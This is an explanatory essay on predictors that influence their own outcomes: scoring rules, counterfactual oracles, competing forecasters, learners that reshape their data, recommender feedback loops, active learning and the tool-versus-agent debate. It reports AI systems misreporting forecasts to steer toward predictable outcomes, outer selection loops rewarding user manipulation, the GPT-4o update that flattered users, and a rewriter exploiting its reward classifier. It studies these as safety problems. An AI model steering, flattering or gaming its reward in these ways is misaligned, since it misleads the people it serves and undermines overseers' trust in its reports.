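To test more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated five, with randomly generated linear reactions, and solved 948 cases. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities, each a list of five numbers, was 0.10. The bounds were loose here, but the errors were not small. These are simplified simulations, and nobody knows how strongly real audiences would react to a forecaster.

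If there are only two outcomes and the prediction's influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rule can in theory bring the best report as close to the truth as desired. Every such rule has a serious practical defect, because the stakes must vary exponentially across the range of probabilities. A human expert might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars on forecasts near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half, and a model trained on such a rule might hardly learn to forecast near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can push the error below a certain level, and when the influence is weak, that level grows at least in proportion to it.

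*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring the forecaster with an unbiased estimate of the distance between its forecast and the distribution that the forecast produced. This leaves out the unpredictability term that rewards steering. It could work for the banks. If two similar banks react to the same announcement but fail independently, with outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ (1 for failure and 0 for survival), the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) averages exactly (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest at the fixed point. This particular estimate needs two independent outcomes from the same announcement, so it can't be used for a question about a single election or war.

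A score of this kind also doesn't determine which honest report to make when there are several. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster graded on squared error and restricted to honest reports would have expected errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so it would avoid 0.6. Refitting doesn't select for lower expected error, and its result depends on where it starts. It ends at 0.1 if it starts just below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts just above.

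### Could a text predictor steer by accident?

Byrnes's solar-cell example involves the same kind of feedback. In it, developers give a system papers about whichever material it names. Byrnes imagined that papers on pyrite tend to be confusing nonsense, while papers on hematite tend to be clear and sensible. A system that looks ahead and prefers the answer with the most coherent expected continuation might name hematite because the papers it then received would be easier to predict.

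The commenter who raised the gradient-descent objection also replied with an argument from probability. Suppose the system gives "pyrite" a 60% chance and "hematite" 40%, and expects one of a hundred equally likely papers to follow "pyrite" but one of only ten to follow "hematite". Each pyrite continuation has a probability of 0.6% and each hematite continuation has 4%, so the most probable individual continuations are about hematite. But the pyrite continuations add up to 60%, so a system that samples from these probabilities will name pyrite 60% of the time, no matter how confusing the papers are.

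The gradient-descent objection applies here too, because an update on a text that says "pyrite" doesn't depend on what might have followed "hematite". When a model's predictions do affect its data, the commenter expected training to approach the first fixed point the model falls into, rather than the one with the most predictable consequences. The bank forecaster behaves the same way when repeated refitting leads it to the report with the highest error.

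Byrnes conceded that preferring hematite on these grounds would be illogical. He still thought a practical system might do it, because it would evaluate a handful of possible stories by rules of thumb, and people who reason like this make similar mistakes. In the conjunction fallacy, for instance, people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

Such errors could persist where they barely reduce accuracy, but nothing in the training signal would make them stronger or more skilful, and a policy of manipulation would need that. The probability argument suggests a more ordinary risk in how developers use the model. If they have it output its most probable continuation instead of sampling, they build in a preference for hematite even if every probability is correct.

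### Asking about a world in which nobody reads the answer

One fix is to reward a predictor only when nobody sees its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle* that works this way. After the oracle answers, a random event, called an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore gets no reward for manipulating its readers, and its best policy is to report what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

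Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. When people did see it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, if a company's fixed amount was 6 and people saw the network predict 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions it learned from, but not on the ones people saw. When people saw a prediction that matched the fixed amount exactly, the company earned 30% more than predicted.

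Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, describes the wrong world. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this premise is false. Suppose a bank would have a 30% chance of failing with no forecast. The oracle forecasts 30%, and its readers then raise the true chance to 38%.

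Which figure someone needs depends on why they are asking. A regulator deciding whether to rescue the bank needs the 30% figure, which describes what will happen if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about warnings, which should become self-negating prophecies by leading people to prevent what was predicted. A depositor who wants to know whether their money is safe needs the 38% figure, because everybody has now seen the forecast.

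The design also works only if the automated system can check the answer without people acting on it. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to run the trial even when the answer is hidden. People must also not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle. The original oracle could anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people read its replacement's answer, so its prediction would again depend on how people react to an oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* puts the erasures only in the oracle's planning model, so no real answers have to be withheld, but that model must then be right about a world in which nobody reads the answer.

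### Making forecasters compete

Another approach still lets people read the forecast but changes the question it answers. Boeken and colleagues consider officials who impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many infections above one-half. In their simplified world, distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. No unconditional forecast can then be correct, because a high one triggers the distancing that prevents the outbreak, and a low one lets the outbreak happen. The *conditional* forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do. This approach works when the forecast affects the outcome only through what it is conditional on, which in this case is distancing.

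But conditional forecasts create a new incentive to misreport. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm's work on decision rules. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed and must choose between project A, which has a 50% chance, and project B, which has 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance, the manager picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the manager always picks the project with the highest forecast chance of success, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

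Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering towards a predictable project then gains nothing, because it raises everybody's score equally. If two forecasters both tell the lie about A, the manager picks B and each gets zero. If one of them instead reports A honestly, A goes ahead, because Hudson has the manager believe the more optimistic forecast for each project. The honest forecaster scores −0.69 and the liar −0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22. Overrating a bad project fails too, since a rival can report the truth about it and score higher once the manager has chosen it.

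An equilibrium of this contest is a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the manager takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this, which suggests that such honesty is unlikely to arise unless someone designs for it.

In a toy experiment, Hudson trained neural networks to predict the results of eight possible actions, letting gradients pass through each prediction's effect on the decision. Models scored in the ordinary way became very accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all the actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training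 also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. When it used two differing predictions from the same model, it reduced steering faster and further than cutting the gradient through the decision did.

The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiment is too small to show what happens when well-informed systems disagree. Honesty about actions not taken is only weakly rewarded, because no outcome tests those forecasts. Forecasts can also still influence the outcome when the list of actions is too coarse. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order, and a forecast of a poor meal could lead the professor to order something cheap. This problem is worse for the bank, because thousands of depositors react instead of one manager, and a conditional forecast would have to specify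 how they all behave.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, since people consult forecasters to decide how to act. His concern is how an oracle chooses between several self-fulfilling answers. Suppose a founder asks how likely their startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. If 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced, an oracle that picks one helps decide the founder's future, using criteria that the question didn't supply.

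The proposed oracle reports a set of probabilities chosen by a rule fixed in advance. Readers might narrow the set and act on only part of it. The rule requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers doing this or from the oracle giving no answer. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which Heitzig proves always exists.

If the oracle must answer with an interval, and people's reactions are well behaved, the interval runs from the probability if the oracle gives no answer to the fixed point that repeated refitting would reach from there. For the bank, refitting would move the probability from 30% to 38%, then 42.8%, and so on towards 50%, so the oracle would answer "between 30% and 50%". If readers settle on any value in that range, the true chance will also be in the range.

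The startup example works out less well. In Heitzig's worked version, vague answers unsettle the founder, and the chance of success with no answer is 40%. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest valid set is then roughly 10% to 26%, plus scattered isolated points up to 40%. It leaves out the 80% and 90% outcomes because refitting from 40% leads down to 10%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 10% to 90%, which is almost no information. Somebody has to choose between the two versions beforehand, but at least the people making that choice can inspect it.

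To compute any of these sets, the oracle must also predict how people would react to answers it never gives. Most of these predictions go untested because only the announced answer is followed by an outcome. Heitzig lists how to estimate these reactions as an open problem.

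## When does a learner start to shape its own data?

Each announcement about the banks changed how many failed, and so changed the data the forecaster learned from next. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this kind of feedback *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own outputs. Designers sometimes want it, for example when a program's collision warnings help drivers avoid collisions.

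A news site might score its recommender, the program that chooses which articles to show, on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score can improve because the predictions get better or because the readers become easier to predict. The second can happen if unpredictable readers leave or if those who stay come to want the same few things. Krueger and colleagues used very small learners to find out when training favours improving the score by making the data easier to predict.

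### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

For example, any classifier would score better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, so the incentive to memorise them is always present. Developers hide this incentive from the classifier by keeping the test answers out of training. On the news site, the recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever some readers are harder to predict than others, but it can't detect that incentive if it learns only from the current click.

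A hidden incentive still exists, and a change in the training method can reveal it even if the score stays the same. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner that ignores it may be too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed.

### A wrong guess that pays off one step later

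In the simplest test, the learner guesses two random numbers, *A* and *B*, at every step. Both average zero and the loss is the squared error, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for *B*, *A* will be exactly zero at the next step.

Suppose *A* and *B* each normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for *B* raises the error on *B* to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on *A*, so the total falls to about 1.25. The learner therefore has quite a large incentive to guess wrongly.

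Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find it, because it treats *A* as given, just as it did the banks' outcomes. It pulls the guess for *B* back towards zero at every step. Learners trained this way almost always passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the task. At the end of each interval, it ranks the learners by their loss on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts every learner's settings. Gradient descent still trains the learners within each interval, and the copying forms an *outer loop* around it.

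Each random value of *B* moves a learner's guess towards that value, so the guesses vary a little. If a guess is above 0.5 just before the ranking, that learner's *A* is zero and its loss tends to be low, so the outer loop is likely to copy it. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the test.

Population size matters because the outer loop can copy only learners that already exist. If each learner had a 1% chance of guessing above 0.5 at the right moment, a population of 10 would contain such a learner about 10% of the time, and a population of 1,000 almost always would. The interval between rounds of copying matters because gradient descent pulls the copied guesses back towards zero, and a shorter interval gives it less time to do this.

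### Cooperating with a past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting now earns the learner half a point more than cooperating, whatever it did last time. But always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −½. The researchers trained the learner only on its current reward, so a truly myopic learner should defect.

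A learner trained with REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, did not cooperate. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training as an outer loop, learners often cooperated if the population was large and the intervals between selection steps were short. To find out why, they replaced it with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last several steps. Learners again cooperated, but only when the total covered more than one step. The inner learner was as myopic as before, so an outer selection loop can add a longer time horizon that the inner learner lacks.

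Population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step, which a longer horizon can't explain. The researchers suspected that this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. Its current score would then include the benefit of its earlier move, so ranking learners by that score would favour cooperators.

They checked this with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They used no outer loop and gave future rewards no weight. In three of the first five runs, the learner still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

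If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, the estimates would average 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its previous action. While it is mostly cooperating, cooperation earns 0 and the occasional random defection earns ½, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the learner switches to defecting. Its first defection earns ½, but each one after that earns −½ because it follows another defection. The estimate falls until cooperation looks better again. In the failed runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07.

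This failure appeared in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers gave the learner an invented memory of a bad defection and started it in a cooperative state. Without that start, the learner always learned to defect. When the failure did appear, it lasted in runs of 50,000 steps. This is evidence that making a learner ignore the future doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that myopic learners usually go wrong.

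Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates, or guesses wrongly about *B*, has moved on by the time the benefit arrives. The next learner receives it instead, so the behaviour no longer improves the first learner's rank. Swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, and the Q-learners passed every time. The worst exception was a population of ten with a one-step interval, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

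### A simulated news site

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and a small network puts one type of article at the top. The network is trained by gradient descent to predict which article the reader will click. That type of reader then becomes more or less loyal to the site, depending on how much the top article interests them. They also become more interested in that type of article, whichever type it was. This second rule imitates the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a claim makes it seem more believable.

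The outer loop ranked 20 recommenders by accuracy every ten steps. These recommenders became accurate sooner than recommenders without the loop, but their readership and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the readership typically consisted of a single type of reader.

Some shift happened without the outer loop too, because the simulation builds it in. It is more informative to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop changed their readers more than those without it, while at low accuracy they changed them less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison is imperfect because a uniform readership is easier to predict, so high accuracy may be partly a result of the shift.

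Context swapping failed here. Every copy of the site starts with the same readers, but they diverge as different recommenders influence them, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for another. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and had no significant effect on the shift when there was one. It worked in the simpler tests because the copies stayed interchangeable, unlike real audiences.

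### From predicting clicks to keeping users

Recommenders in use today range from click predictors to systems with explicit long-term rewards. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), which describes work at the music service Spotify, reports that recommenders in the industry commonly predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item, then show the highest-scoring item. The paper describes an alternative that also predicts an item's "stickiness", meaning how strong a listening habit the user will form with it. Recommendations are then scored partly on the future behaviour they are expected to produce. This increased engagement in repeated A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users.

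Retention is difficult to reward directly because whether somebody is still using an app in three months is a single piece of information that arrives late and could reflect any of thousands of recommendations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewarding earlier signals instead, such as whether a recommendation leads into a "rabbit hole" of related items. This also raised retention in a long A/B test.

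*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube automates changes to its ranking model. The model learns from a reward based on what users do within a session. In an outer loop, agents built on Google's Gemini language models rewrite the model's optimiser, its architecture and even its reward. The agents test these changes first on stored data and then on live users, where they choose among them using business metrics that can take days or weeks to arrive. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results.

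In one case, an agent devised a reward with a new signal of whether the user was actively engaging with the site. This reward raised the main metric by 0.05% across YouTube and by 0.17% on the part of the site where it ran. In another, the agent tuned four numbers in the reward using only live results, and in two weeks found a combination that months of manual attempts had missed. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several other systems in which language models develop recommenders in a closed loop.

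The structure closely resembles the simulated news site. The ranking model trains on sessions, but the upper level selects over days or weeks. The upper level can therefore favour a configuration that changes users' habits in ways no single session would reward. The agents also run on the order of a hundred experiments a week, while engineers run ten or fewer, and in the small tests a larger population made exploitation more likely.

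Unlike population-based training, which copied the learners' parameters directly, the YouTube agents choose only designs, and the ranking model then trains from data. A/B tests also limit what selection can reward. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that only a small group of users sees the new model during a test, while creators and the popularity of content continue to respond to the old one. A candidate can therefore gain from changing the habits of its test users, but hardly at all from changing what creators make. The incentive to change users' interests is present, and probably revealed to the upper level, but nobody has shown that the system pursues it. Wang and colleagues report metrics, not changes in those interests.

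The outer loop can also be a group of people choosing between models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company attributed this to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI also decided to launch the update because of good A/B test results, even though some testers felt the model was slightly "off".

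Four employees described those results in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. Users preferred the version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, return rates had reportedly become key measures of success for ChatGPT, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

A thumbs-up rewards a single reply, while a daily return rate depends on how a whole series of replies affects a person. A single launch decision selects much more weakly than thousands of rounds of copying, and the ratings alone may explain the flattery. But the return rate gave the company a reason to keep a model that the ratings had already pushed toward flattery.

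### Do recommenders change what people want?

In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, exposure always increased interest. Researchers have struggled to establish whether it does so in reality, partly because their experiments have usually turned the recommender off. A large study during the 2020 US election, for example, replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes.

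For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed party allegiance or hostility between parties.

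The asymmetry seems to come from whom people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users who later turned the ranking off kept following the same accounts. This may explain the null result from Facebook and Instagram, since turning off a ranked feed doesn't undo the choices people made while using it. But people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may also differ from everyone else in ways that Gauthier and colleagues couldn't measure.

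The main evidence for stable tastes comes from a much larger experiment. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform that replaced the personalised feeds of two million users with randomly chosen posts, while six million others kept theirs. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer posts attacking minorities and spent 35% less time on the platform. But they became 18% more likely to share such a post when they saw one, and users with a strong interest in these posts went looking for more. A follow-up survey found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the groups. Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes drive most of their behaviour.

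That is good evidence that a month of random posts doesn't change tastes much. It is weaker evidence about how the tastes arose, because the users had already spent time with the personalised feed, and on X, turning on the ranking made the difference.

A longer experiment suggests that feeds can change attitudes, though only slightly. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings, most of them designed to reduce polarisation, together lowered hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has grown in an average two and a half years in recent decades. The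 extension worked only on desktop computers, so people's phones still showed the usual feeds.

People's behaviour can change without their tastes changing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a video platform showed some users reminder videos for a week. Their engagement rose and stayed higher after the campaign ended. The explanation that best fits the data is that users' reactions during the campaign gave the recommender more information about what they already liked, which it then used to serve them better.

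Recommenders can also reshape their data when nothing selects for it. Moro (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated systems that recommend places to eat in four American metropolitan areas and then retrain on the visits they caused. Under every algorithm, at least a fifth of venues stopped receiving visits, and more than half of that loss came from the retraining. The usual test of accuracy on past visits can't detect this, because the suggestions being tested don't affect where people go. The process resembles the bank forecaster's yearly refitting, which moved towards a stable point without any search for a better score.

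Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that when a feed ranks posts by engagement, the people who post learn what will spread, which gradually changes what everyone can see. A feed could have little effect on any one reader's beliefs and still change the whole body of posts that the recommender learns from, an effect that experiments on individual users don't measure.

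These experiments suggest that feeds change whom people follow and modestly shift some of their opinions, but they have not shown that feeds remake people's basic tastes. Krueger and colleagues compared otherwise similar recommenders with and without an outer loop, but none of the field experiments did, so they can't show whether selection favoured the changes they found.

Longer tests would help to answer this. Samsun Knight, in whose theoretical model exposure shapes taste, recommends that platforms evaluate recommenders over the time that tastes take to form, since short A/B tests miss the process. But if a platform then chooses the version with the most engagement over that period, it rewards recommenders for forming whatever tastes keep people watching. One design for safe predictors avoids this by forbidding developers from selecting models based on their results in deployment. A platform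 could instead reject any recommender that changed its users' tastes, but that would create an incentive to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues think it is often better to have no incentive either way, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

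## Does choosing which examples to learn from make a system an agent?

The recommenders changed their future training data as a side effect of serving users. In *active learning*, developers deliberately let a model choose its data. The model selects the unlabelled examples that are likely to improve it most, and these are then labelled. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, explains that this is useful because labels can be very expensive. For instance, a trained linguist can take nearly seven hours to mark the individual speech sounds in one minute of audio.

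A model that requests labels is choosing which examples to learn from. According to a well-known argument, the benefits of such choices will push predictors towards becoming agents.

### Ten questions instead of hundreds

Suppose a road floods whenever the river beside it rises above a certain height, but nobody knows that height. The weather service has the river's height for 1,023 past days, and a clerk can check old newspapers to see whether the road flooded on any given day. If the days are sorted by height, the cut-off could be between any two neighbouring days, below the lowest or above the highest, which makes 1,024 possible places.

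The clerk looks up the middle day. If the road flooded that day, the cut-off is lower, and if it stayed dry, the cut-off is higher, so 512 possible places for the cut-off remain either way. Each further look-up, at the middle of what remains, halves that number, and the tenth look-up leaves one.

A clerk who picks days at random usually has to look up both days next to the cut-off to locate it exactly. This takes 683 look-ups on average and can take all 1,023. Even narrowing its location to about 1% of the days takes roughly 200 random look-ups, compared with seven chosen ones.

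Settles uses a similar example to show how much active learning can reduce the number of labels needed. To reach an error rate of ε, the number of labeled examples grows like 1/ε if they are picked at random, but only like log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. But this is a toy problem with one dimension and no noise, and gains on real data are usually smaller. In a test of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, a model reached 81% accuracy with thirty examples chosen by active learning and 73% with thirty picked at random. Settles also lists studies in which active learning did worse than random choice. The chosen examples also suit the model that chose them, and may be less useful for training a different kind of model later.

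### How a formula picks the next question

An active learner ranks the examples it could ask about with a formula called an *acquisition function*. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed one that researchers still use widely:

H[*y* | *x*, *D*] − E[H[*y* | *x*, *θ*]]

Here *x* is an example, *y* is its unknown label and *D* is the data so far. Each *θ* is one version of the model still plausible given those data, and E is the average over all such versions. H is the entropy, or the average surprise on learning the label. The first term is the uncertainty of the combined forecast, and the second is the average uncertainty of the separate versions. The difference is large when the versions are each fairly confident but disagree.

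Suppose two equally plausible versions of a flood model remain, and the clerk could look up either of two days:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Combined forecast | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day the versions disagree about | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Day that is pure noise | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The combined forecast is equally uncertain about both days, but only the first day's answer would help show which version is right. The second day's answer would give no information about either version. A cruder rule that picks the example with the most uncertain combined forecast would rank the two days equally. Houlsby and colleagues point out that such a rule can keep choosing noisy examples.

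The formula is myopic, since it accounts for only the next answer. The best set of questions is generally too hard to compute, but choosing questions one at a time can come close. The formula also gives equal weight to all information about the model. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that using it can therefore lead to requests for labels with little relevance to the predictions people want, and proposes scoring the expected improvement in those predictions instead.

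A rule like this is somewhat goal-directed, because expected information gain explains which examples it selects. But a programmer wrote the rule, and it ranks examples by how much they are expected to reduce the model's own uncertainty. This seems closer to a thermostat than to an agent with plans for the road.

### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal that advanced AI could remain a tool. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky had used Google Maps as an example of such a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it.

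Gwern expects agents to outcompete such tools, partly because people want things done and human approval is slow. If a person accounts for half the delay in each trade, no improvement to the trading program can more than double its speed. The other reason is that agency improves prediction itself. Some examples teach a model far more than others, and some problems need far more computation. A system that controls these choices can therefore learn more from the same resources. Gwern finds such choices at every level of a system:

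| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single computation | Which parts of the input to process, and for how long | Attention mechanisms |
| Training | Which examples to use next, and how large a step to take | Learned learning rates |
| Data collection | Which labels or new examples to request | Active learning |
| Design | The network's settings and structure | Automated architecture search |
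| The outside world | Which actions or experiments to try | AlphaGo playing against itself after learning from human games |

Gwern also gives what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can always choose to take no action except answering, which makes it a tool, and it can do better where other actions help. Gwern says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for it to benefit from exploring.

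These conditions matter because training may not find the best way to use extra options, even though having them can't lower the best achievable score. Some of the active learners in Settles's survey would have done better by choosing at random. Station B fails the second condition in any deployment shorter than thirty days, because the forecaster stops before it makes up its early losses.

In this argument, "agency" also covers everything from weighting the words in a sentence to trading shares. The clerk's halving rule counts as agency in this sense, yet it cuts 683 look-ups to ten without any reward or learned policy. Simple, untrained rules can therefore provide much of the benefit of choosing examples.

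Gwern could reply that hand-written rules don't last. The essay quotes Jeff Dean of Google, who suggested using machine learning wherever programmers now use rules of thumb to make decisions. It also describes how YouTube replaced a recommender that predicted the next video with one trained by REINFORCE, which accounted for later effects. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years.

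A different reply is that even a system that acts gets most of its intelligence from a component that only predicts and was trained on static data. *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares a language model to a forklift, which lets an ordinary driver lift more than a champion weightlifter but has no goals of its own. The post points out that the vast majority of the computation behind GPT models went into learning to continue text.

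This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence requires agency, but a weaker one to the claim that people will build agents. The post says that the forklift's driver could be another AI, and that prompting or further training can turn the model into an agent. Developers have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning since 2023. Pretraining also doesn't have to use whatever text comes next in the file.

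### Choosing from a stored pool

*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects text at every step of pretraining. For each candidate passage, the method estimates how much one update on that passage would improve the model's predictions on a reference set. It then samples mostly from the high-scoring passages and penalizes redundancy. Average accuracy across ten benchmarks was 2.2% higher than with random selection, and the method added 4.7% to the computation. Savings can be larger in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. *HARP* (2026) reports using about 75 times fewer examples than training on the full dataset.

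Methods like OPUS gain nothing by favouring easy text. A passage the model already predicts perfectly produces no update, so it can't improve predictions on the reference set. The text is also stored, so selecting one passage doesn't change what any other passage contains.

But looking only one step ahead has costs. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compared selection rules over a sequence of stages, such as general instructions followed by mathematics and then code. Each rule chose a quarter of the data:

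| Rule | Score on the current stage | Points later lost on earlier stages | Score on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.2 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 8.6 | 48.1 |
| Largest gradient | 62.4 | 9.4 | 46.5 |
| Long-horizon formula | 61.4 | 3.9 | 58.2 |

Choosing the examples with the largest gradients gave the best immediate score but the most forgetting, probably because it kept pushing the model in a few similar directions. The long-horizon formula adds bonuses for variety and for examples that resemble likely future tasks, and a penalty for repeatedly choosing the same kind of example.

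These results give developers a practical reason to prefer longer horizons. However, Yang and colleagues wrote the long-term terms into the formula by hand. The rule accounts for later stages, but nobody trained it by rewarding what happened in them, so it has had no chance to learn unexpected ways to raise its score.

### When reward trains the chooser

Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025) do use reward to train a selection policy in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*. They group the examples into clusters by meaning, and the policy adds clusters one at a time until it has selected 5% of the data. At each step, the reward is how much adding the new cluster to a small model's training data lowers that model's loss on a separate validation set. Because the rewards add up to the total improvement, a policy trained on that total can add an unhelpful cluster now if it will make later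 clusters more useful, which is the same trade-off as choosing Station B.

On a hate-speech dataset, a larger model trained on the best policy's selection reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 83.2% when trained on all the data. But five of the six reward-trained policies did worse than random selection on that dataset, and on the other three datasets none of the six matched training on all the data. The highest hate-speech score, 94.0%, came from a search that used a learned estimate of the reward to decide which selections to try. The experiment used small models, but it gives little reason to think trained selection policies will easily replace simpler methods.

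Since the validation set is fixed, such a policy can't improve its score by choosing easier test questions. It could still select training data that suit this validation set without improving the model more generally.

At the scale of pretraining, scoring a selection by its effect on a model usually takes too much compute. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, scoring the data with predefined metrics. If a policy gradient trains the selector on these metrics alone, the reward doesn't depend on what the model learns from the data. Training then doesn't reward the selector for planning for the model's future, but it can reward the selector for exploiting flaws in the metrics.

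*RePro* (2025) gives an example of a model exploiting its reward. It trained a language model to rewrite web pages for pretraining, and one version was rewarded by a classifier that works well for selecting good pages. That version tended to write in an academic tone, which the classifier scored highly. A rewriter can exploit a flawed classifier further than a selector can, because it can keep producing new overrated pages instead of only picking existing ones.

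### When people supply the answers

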